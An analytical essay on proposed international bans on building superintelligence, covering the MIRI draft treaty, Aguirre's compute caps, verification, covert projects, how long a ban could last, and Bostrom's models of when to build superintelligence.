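A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) described how such a prohibition could work. Its draft treaty is much more detailed than the statement, which doesn't specify who would judge its two conditions. Scientists would have to agree on a forecast, and nobody has said how many must agree. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That was clearly not a consensus that superintelligence would be safe, but people could disagree about whether 5% would be low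 enough.

Public support is no easier to define. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited polling in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But superintelligence would affect everyone, and a majority in one country can't consent for people in another. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that would be somewhat easier to check, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

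### Defining something that doesn't exist

A law could define superintelligence by what it can do. Scher and colleagues define it as an AI with superhuman cognitive abilities that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This captures what they fear, though an AI that outdid every scientist but couldn't kill everyone would meet Bostrom's definition and not theirs. A law based on their definition would also be hard to enforce. Nobody could safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity, and developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. By the time a court had conclusive evidence of a breach, it might be too late to act.

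A law could instead limit training compute, which developers can estimate before they start. Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk (*Keep the Future Human*, 2025, chapter "How to not build AGI"). The law would also have to say which operations count. If a company spends 10²⁷ FLOP on a large model and then uses its answers to train a small one with 10²³ FLOP, an inspector who looked only at the second run would miss 99.99% of the total. The accounting rules Aguirre proposes in the same book would count the large model's training toward the small model's total.

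Finally, a law could forbid the research that leads to superintelligence. This would apply even to someone who needed very few chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, while allowing work on particular applications. Lawyers would struggle to separate the two. For example, Google's researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text, and a regulator might well have approved it as an application, but it became the basis of nearly all general-purpose AI.

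Scher and colleagues therefore combine all three. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI with a certain capability, but a developer breaks it by exceeding a compute limit or doing forbidden research. Anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the model could do.

### Parties and thresholds in the MIRI draft

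*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, drawing on the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a coalition that would start with the United States and China. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to include every country. To encourage others to join, it would sell AI chips only to members.

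The United States and China would at first be the only members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan's chip factories are a difficulty because China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

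Under the draft, developers could do new training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to hand over their code and data for inspection, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

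Developers have already trained models with more compute than this cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. People could keep using those models, because anyone can download many of them and nobody could recall every copy. But developers could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they expect methods to improve before any treaty comes into force.

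### Finding the chips and watching them

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training if they don't know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips designed for AI), or other chips with the same total computing power, would have to keep them in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

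Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, aiming to monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest clusters would take two years. This doesn't quite fit the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips. The timetable looks more realistic than the deadline, especially as Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

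Governments could search for existing chips through sales records, interviews with technicians, satellite images and electricity use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Tracking new chips should be easier, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, so new chips may become harder to track.

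Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The draft would allow running a finished model, known as inference, but not training a large new one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could install slow cables to hinder training. They could also measure power use, or repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

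The draft treaty assumes that running existing models is fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. That is much harder to believe now that METR has found, in 2026, that Anthropic's own AI had probably caused most of the recent speed-up in the company's research. If models can do AI research, inspectors must check what people are asking them to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be far more difficult and might become impossible. A treaty signed today would therefore need stricter controls on the use of existing models than their draft contains.

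### Restricting research and enforcing the rules

Even if states capped compute, models could still improve through better methods. States would therefore have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. They would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites, which would make violations easier to hide. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that had once done AI research.

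Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Watching the few hundred would help much more against the next small advance in current methods than against an outsider with a different approach.

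A state that suspected a violation could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council must approve every such inspection by consensus, so under the current draft China and America could each veto inspections on their own soil. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country would still have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum.

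If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the draft treaty would let any member take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

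### Aguirre's higher limits

Aguirre would allow a thousand times as much training compute, up to 10²⁷ FLOP. He would also limit how fast an AI system may run to 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or any system running at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. These caps would permit nearly everything developers were doing when he proposed them. He intends them to stop a runaway to superintelligence, but doubts they would prevent less extreme AI that could still cause great harm. He relies on safety regulation, and on making developers legally liable for the most dangerous systems, to address that risk.

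Aguirre also hopes to depend less on inspectors. Chips could contain locks, like those in mobile phones, that allow them to connect only to approved chips and to work only while a regulator renews their licence. He thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues disagree, at least for states, because they expect chip owners to get round current security. They cite an estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. The locks might well restrain companies, which would risk prosecution, but a government with good engineers could take a chip apart in secret. So Aguirre's plan could probably start sooner within the United States, while an agreement with China would need something closer to MIRI's inspections.

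A limit on speed has an advantage over a limit on training, because it also applies to finished models. But a company might run many copies, each below the limit, and have them share the work. Aguirre intends the limit to cover connected systems, so regulators would have to decide when separate copies were working as one system.

### How long would a fixed cap last?

A fixed cap on training compute blocks a capability only until better methods allow it to be trained within the cap. If a capability takes N operations today and methods become g times as efficient each year, it will fall under a cap of c operations after ln(N/c)/ln(g) years. Aguirre's cap would immediately allow a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now. The same capability would fall under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after 6.3 years if efficiency tripled every year, and after 3.9 years if it improved sixfold every year.

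The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. Over that range, MIRI's cap would hold for about 4 to 12 years. The sixfold estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite for modern models is slightly faster than the top of the range. If Cotra is right that methods at Anthropic have lately been improving two to three times as fast as before, the current rate may be even higher than sixfold a year. Doubling the speed of a threefold trend makes it ninefold, and the cap would then last 3.1 years.

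Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of average progress. The figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is an example, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. Each additional factor of ten in the compute needed would add 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

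The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the cap, and Aguirre would give his international agency the same power. But the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. With threefold progress each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single chip after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. This is the main reason they want restrictions on research.

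### Do limits on compute slow the research too?

The estimates of threefold and sixfold progress come from a period when researchers' compute grew every year. Under a strict ban they would have less, so progress should slow. How much it slows depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Cotra assumes that research output depends on the square root of labour and of compute for experiments. By that rough estimate, researchers with a hundredth of the compute and the same labour would produce a tenth as much. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, MIRI's cap would last 63 years instead of 6.3.

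However, a cap on the size of each run doesn't by itself reduce total compute. A laboratory that may not do one run of 10²⁷ FLOP can still do a thousand runs of 10²⁴. Aguirre's cap would allow almost any experiment researchers wanted to do on a new method, so it would probably slow them very little. MIRI's draft would slow them more, because it would ban unapproved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. Researchers could still discover methods that work in small models, but they would struggle to learn which also work in large ones.

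AI labour could undo much of this slowdown. In the same calculation, a hundredfold increase in labour would make up for a hundredfold loss of compute, so progress would return to its old speed if existing models could supply that labour. This is another reason to monitor how people use existing models. Nobody has observed AI research under a serious shortage of chips, so the 63 years is an illustration, not a forecast.

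### Covert projects

The most common worry about a ban is that someone will cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, MIRI's treaty would have inspectors, and a large AI project is harder to hide than a laboratory. The table uses Scher and colleagues' judgements of how easily governments could find a cluster, and their assumptions about chip speed.

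| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 320 years |

A secret project small enough to escape notice could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in days or months, but it couldn't get near 10²⁷. So if superintelligence needs at least 10²⁷ FLOP, a ban could still work even if inspectors missed some small clusters. That safety margin shrinks as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, then after 6.3 years a project with 1,000 hidden chips could do in 12 days what would take it 32 years now. Secret research is therefore more worrying than secret chips alone, particularly because a state could keep its discoveries to itself.

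A state might also break the ban openly. The draft lets countries keep their large data centres for inference, and a government that threw out the inspectors could use 100,000 H100s to train a 10²⁷ FLOP model in four months, or a million to do it in less than two weeks. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since Scher and colleagues think rebuilding them could take a decade or more. But they decided that the added safety wasn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI. As a compromise, they mention installing switches that let America and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Each government would then have to trust the other not to use the switches in an ordinary quarrel.

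### Efficient algorithms on ordinary hardware

Human brains learn from far less data than today's models. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that much more efficient methods are possible, and someone who found one might not need a data centre. A few researchers with ordinary computers could work on such methods without attracting attention.

Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want a legal and respectable career, and that few would continue if universities stopped teaching the subject, journals stopped publishing it and nobody paid for it. This seems right for most of the field, and a researcher without colleagues to learn from would progress much more slowly. But the ban has to stop everyone. Under the draft, the technical body would test models from legal, medium-sized runs for signs that methods were still improving. These tests would reveal new ideas that spread gradually,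 but not a breakthrough that its inventor kept secret, and no one has suggested a good way to find one.

### Surveillance and limits on publication

Some people would oppose the treaty even if it worked, because it would have governments read companies' code and data, question scientists and suppress papers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point out that governments already do similar things in other fields. America keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and since 1946 its law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

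It isn't clear that this law is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also use America's control of cryptography as a military technology as a precedent, but Barnett and colleagues cite it as a restriction that failed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, and that the measure may not work.

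Aguirre's plan would intrude less, because regulators would need to know only how much the largest clusters were computing and wouldn't see the data or the models. He still expects objections about privacy. His plan avoids most of the surveillance by allowing research on algorithms, but that research would also make his cap ineffective sooner. Nobody has yet designed a ban that would last for decades without interfering with researchers.

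### Losing useful AI

Opponents also argue that a ban would give up AI that could cure diseases or make people richer. Under MIRI's draft, people would keep the models they have, and developers could still build systems for tasks such as diagnosis and drug discovery. Much of the benefit would remain, since businesses are still learning how to use existing models.

The losses would grow, however. Developers could make only limited changes to today's general-purpose models, so these would slowly go out of date. Running them would stay expensive, because the treaty restricts research into better chips. Specialised systems might also suffer, since many are adapted from general ones. Aguirre's higher cap would avoid most of these losses for now. The choice between the two caps therefore depends largely on how much compute one thinks a dangerous system needs. Someone who thinks 10²⁵ FLOP might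 be enough could hardly accept Aguirre's cap, but there is little reason to accept MIRI's if one is confident that 10²⁶ is safe.

### Abuse of the enforcement powers

A government could use the treaty as an excuse to attack an enemy or to spy on its own citizens. The draft contains some protections. A state that attacks must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, must not seize territory or overthrow a government, and must submit to review by the executive council.

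But these protections are weak against the two most powerful members. If the council decides by consensus, the United States could block a finding that an American attack was unjustified, and China could do the same for a Chinese attack. The council can also amend the treaty without the consent of the other members. A country that objected could leave, but only by giving up its AI chips and accepting that it might be bombed if others suspected it of building superintelligence.

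Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence, and nobody could then remove them. That is a good argument for a ban, but it doesn't justify giving two governments so much power over the rest. States without a seat could vote on amendments, and independent judges could review attacks. These changes might slow some decisions, but they would give India or Brazil much more reason to sign.

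## Could a ban last for ever, and what would be lost if it did?

Scher and colleagues think the conditions for ending their treaty might take decades to meet. Borretti wants a permanent ban, as does Stop AI, a civil-resistance group that asks governments to forbid smarter-than-human AI. Such a ban would have to survive every war, economic crisis and change of government, so even a very small chance of failure each year would add up.

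### When delay becomes avoidance

Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year. The probability that it lasts n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for a century and less than 0.01 for five centuries. On average it lasts 100 years. If the yearly chance stays constant, the ban is certain to fail eventually, so it can only delay superintelligence.

If the yearly chance of failure starts at 1% but halves every 25 years, the chances add up to only about 0.37 over all future years. The probability that the ban never fails is then about e^(−0.37), or 0.69. In general, a ban can last for ever only if the sum of its yearly chances of failure is finite.

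| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 25 years | 71% | 69% | 69% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 100 years | 48% | 25% | 23% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 25 years, but never falls below 0.1% | 71% | 47% | 0% |

The last row matters most in practice, since it's hard to believe that any human institution's chance of failing could fall towards zero indefinitely. The ban in that row would still have an even chance of lasting about 450 years. A constant 1% chance of failure a year might be acceptable to someone who only wants fifty years to work on alignment, though the ban would have about a 40% chance of failing within that time.

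### What could make the chance fall?

A ban might become more secure as people got used to it. After two generations without legal research on general-purpose AI, few people would have the skills to restart it, and ambitious students would have no reason to learn them. Inspectors would have more experience. The United States and China might also become friendlier, so each would have less to gain from cheating.

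A ban can also seem safer over time even though nothing about it has changed. Suppose we don't know whether a new ban is robust, with a 0.1% yearly chance of failing, or fragile, with a 5% chance, and we think the two are equally likely. We would then put the chance of failure in the first year at about 2.6%. If the ban is still in force after fifty years, it is probably robust, and our estimate of the yearly chance falls to about 0.5%. But that estimate can never fall below 0.1%, so a long record of success is poor evidence that a ban will last for ever, even though it is good evidence that the ban will last a while.

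Other things would raise the yearly chance of the ban failing. People who agreed to it after a frightening accident would die, and their grandchildren might not see why it was needed. Most importantly, superintelligence would become cheaper to build if methods and chips kept improving. If the yearly chance of failure started at 1% and doubled every 25 years, the ban would have less than a 0.5% chance of lasting a century. *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that once people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, prevention would become more burdensome and fail sooner. It therefore argues, as Scher and colleagues do, for restricting research as well as chips.

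### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) concerns the kind of society that could keep dangerous technologies under control indefinitely. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, or reliably tell its colour before drawing it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released nuclear energy by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Cities would probably not have survived for long, since a few people in every large population want to cause as much destruction as they can.

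The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate against their individual interests. People's motives are also so varied that some would misuse almost any technology. Because changing everyone's motives seems hopeless, Bostrom concentrates on preventive policing, which could stop individuals, and global governance, which could stop states. He illustrates extreme policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building this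 now, and he warns that a tyrant could misuse it.

For superintelligence, the two kinds of control would matter at different times. As long as building it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, governments could prevent it by agreeing among themselves, and would hardly need to watch ordinary people. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, another of the book's companion pages, claims that if the world stops now, enforcement need be no more invasive for the average person than nuclear non-proliferation. That seems plausible for the chips but less so for the research, because officials can't count ideas the way they can count chips.

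If superintelligence ever became possible on a home computer, governments would need something closer to the panopticon. Suppose that, without policing, an average of one attempt a year would succeed. The chance of at least one success in a year would be 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the police would have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. To keep halving it every 25 years, they would have to stop about 99.94% of such attempts a century later. No police force has come close to this for any crime that people can commit at home. So the best way to avoid needing a police state later may be to restrict research now, although many people will object to that too.

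Strong global governance would also be dangerous. A world authority could end the race between states, but whoever controlled it would have the chips and the inspectors, and nobody could stop them from building a superintelligence for themselves. Bostrom's hypothesis also makes a permanent ban look harder. If the urn contains other black balls, the authority has to keep all of those out of use too, without a superintelligence to help.

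### Plan A and Plan S

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story about what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios that progress should be spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026). The main alternative the group considers is Plan S, a nearly complete shutdown of AI development for as long as it can be sustained.

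The group objects that Plan S would fail before anyone had made good use of the time. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a full pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that the race would then resume, possibly when relations between the powers were worse. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, points to arms control. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the last of them expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

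A yearly failure rate of 3% would roughly fit the history of START, and would give a ban about a 5% chance of lasting a century. But other treaties suggest a lower rate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, although the Soviet Union's cheating on the latter shows that a treaty can stay in force even when a member ignores its limits.

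Alexander gives further reasons to hurry. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A state that hid the remaining 1.5% might need somewhat more than ten years to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Training would also get cheaper, and dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics would continue in the meantime. He thinks these reasons justify a delay of "decades and not centuries".

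Readers of the announcement disputed the claim that the race would resume at once if the agreement collapsed. One wanted both countries to destroy their chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and many of the existing chips, and to disperse the engineers who know how to make them, a step that Scher and colleagues had decided against. If the agreement then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train an advanced AI, and diplomats could use that time to restore the agreement. Suppose the ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, but diplomats repair 80% of the breakdowns before anyone trains an advanced AI. The chance of irreparable failure is then 0.2% a year, and the ban has an 82% chance of lasting a century, rather than 37% without the repairs.

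A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this version of Plan S might be at least as good as Plan A, but objected that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner far more power in a world that had given up advanced computing. A secret project using them might improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold by 2040, while negotiations were still going on. The reader answered that chips tend to wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that a secret superintelligence would have no robot industry or drone army to take over, whereas under Plan A it would have plenty of both.

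The reader also expected fairly little damage outside the AI industry, which is optimistic because the same factories make processors for phones and ordinary computers. But he may well be right that governments could control machines more easily than ideas. He imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper on training data while regulators in other countries, busy with a hundred complaints, slowly worked out that the company's model had become smarter. Plan A depends on regulators noticing such things in time, while under Plan S they would need to notice whether someone was building a chip factory.

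### What happens when a ban fails

When a ban ends, developers may jump ahead by using chips and methods that improved while it was in force. People call this unused progress an overhang. Suppose that during a twenty-year ban methods improve by 20% a year and chips by 10%. By the end, a given budget would buy about 257 times as much effective compute. At the rate of growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues describe, this would be about 2.3 years of progress, all available at once. If methods had continued to improve threefold a year and chips 1.5-fold, the overhang would be about 12 years of progress. A ban on training that left research and chipmaking alone could therefore make the eventual arrival of superintelligence very abrupt, while Plan S with the factories destroyed might leave no overhang.

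Plan A is open to the same objection, because it would let countries go on building data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the extra compute "dry tinder" for a faster and more dangerous takeoff later. It adds that an ineffective pause can use up political will and any lead a careful developer had. It still says that a naive slowdown is probably better than nothing, but that managing a slowdown well matters more than whether there is one.

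The danger of a restart depends on what researchers learned during the ban as well as on how abrupt the restart is. If they had learned how to make a superintelligence safe, a fast restart might be less dangerous than a slow race today. This is one reason Plan A calls for AI systems, kept under close guard, to work on alignment during the delay. A twenty-year ban that also stopped alignment research would achieve little.

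Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worries about overhangs too, but also that a ban could become permanent. A moratorium that politicians presented as brief could turn into what he calls a "permaban", because each time it was due to end, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. If the officials are always healthy people in middle age, each new generation of them may have good personal reasons to wait, and the ban may never end. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. The danger is greatest under a strict global agreement, because the work could not continue in any country. A looser agreement avoids this danger, but may leave superintelligence to be developed by covert projects and uncooperative states.

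### Could enhanced humans end the ban?

A ban could last only until somebody is competent to end it. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help humanity through the transition to superintelligence. Some of the readers who preferred Plan S had the same idea. One compared deciding about superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. A population with an average IQ three standard deviations (about 45 points) higher would probably see options that nobody has thought of. It might postpone superintelligence further, or start from emulations of wise people instead of building an AI from scratch.

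The member of the project who replied doubted both the timing and the benefit. He thought that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, since parents would probably wait to see how the first enhanced children turned out, and that it was very unlikely even within 60 years. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 67% chance of lasting 40 years, but only a 30% chance if the yearly risk were 3%.

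A small group of exceptionally able researchers could be ready sooner. A commenter who works on gene editing thought that engineering embryos would quite likely work within a couple of decades, but that enhancing adults would be much harder. The children would need about twenty more years to grow up, so the group would probably not be ready for about 40 years.

It is also unclear whether cleverer people would be more careful. The project's member pointed out that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are extremely intelligent. The reader replied that most enhanced people would want to stop the few who raced. That may be right, but most people today also say they oppose the race, and their opposition has not stopped it. Higher intelligence would surely help with the technical problem of alignment, but it is much less certain to improve people's judgement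 about when to stop, and a ban designed to end with enhancement depends on both.

### How long would be worth waiting?

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Some 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which means that it counts only the interests of people alive now. It assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that with a safe superintelligence they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which implies about 1,400 years. If superintelligence would kill everyone with probability x, building it at once increases life expectancy when

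(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People could also wait while researchers made it safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r. Expected years of life are greatest if people wait for

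t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or don't wait at all if this is negative. It follows that they should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table combines this threshold with some of the waiting times given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at a risk of | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
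| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, a very long wait is best only when the risk is very high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, people needn't wait long, and if it hardly falls at all, they gain little by waiting. In further versions of the model, he discounts future years by 3%, which lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Also assuming that life would be twice as good after superintelligence arrives shortens it to 6.7 years, and adding the assumption that people are reluctant to gamble with their lives lengthens it to 8.4. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system, so he favours moving quickly until somebody can build it and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully.

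The short waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40, meaning that 2.5% of people die each year. In fact, about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the same formula uses the actual death rate and risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, they should wait roughly ten years instead of eight months. This still doesn't justify a permanent ban, but it leaves room for a delay about as long as Plan A's.

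The best time also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the very poor have the least to lose and are least able to wait, so Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off is a reason to go faster. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the whole approach. His *Full speed ahead* describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own, and he leaves the interests of future generations for another paper.

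### Future generations and permanent stagnation

Counting future generations makes waiting much more attractive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing the risk to humanity's long-term survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would take up only 1% of that time.

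However, a delay also exposes people to other dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people should stop waiting when the yearly gain in safety no longer exceeds the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose that AI would cause extinction with a probability of 20% today, that this probability shrinks by a tenth each year, and that all other causes together have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. On Binder's rule, people should wait about 29 years. If the other dangers were a tenth as great, they should wait about 51 years. So even someone who cares mainly about the far future may have reason to end a ban within a lifetime, provided that alignment research continues to make progress.

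On this view, a permanent ban would be far worse than a delay. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that either wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. He includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology possible. If ten billion people lived on Earth at a time, each for a century, there would still be about 5 × 10¹⁶ lives over the next 500 million years, and it seems strange to call that a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Bostrom would compare it with what people might have had instead, which could include many times more lives around other stars. Whether a lasting ban would lead to stagnation depends on what else people could achieve. A ban that applied only to AI might not close off that larger future, since enhanced humans or emulations might still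 reach it, though more slowly.

Even the best-known advocates of a ban would regret a permanent one. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They think humanity doesn't have to choose between having superintelligence now and never having it. In the meantime they want faster biomedical research, with help from narrow AI, and they recommend preserving the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them. Nobody knows whether people could be revived this way, but if they could, most of the loss from waiting that Bostrom calculates would disappear.

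### Lasting refusal and narrower AI

Borretti's objection, that machines would leave humans economically useless, would be just as strong after a very long delay. In *On Inevitability*, he considers the common proposal that governments should tax an automated economy and pay everyone an income. Today a state needs its citizens to work, so it has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Once machines produced all its revenue, it would gain nothing from supporting them. They couldn't strike, since nobody would need their labour, and they couldn't rebel if an AI watched them all. He therefore expects no law to protect them for ever.

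This is a serious argument, and Plan A's hope of handing some power to well-aligned AIs doesn't fully answer it, because somebody must first decide whom those AIs will serve. But the argument assumes that institutions eventually fail, as any institution with a constant chance of failure will, and that applies to the ban Borretti wants too. If no law can protect unemployed citizens for ever, it is hard to see how a law against building superintelligence could last for ever, when governments might have much to gain from breaking it. He could reply that a ban leaves people with the economic power to defend it. That would lower the chance of the ban failing in any given year, but it wouldn't make that chance fall towards zero over time.

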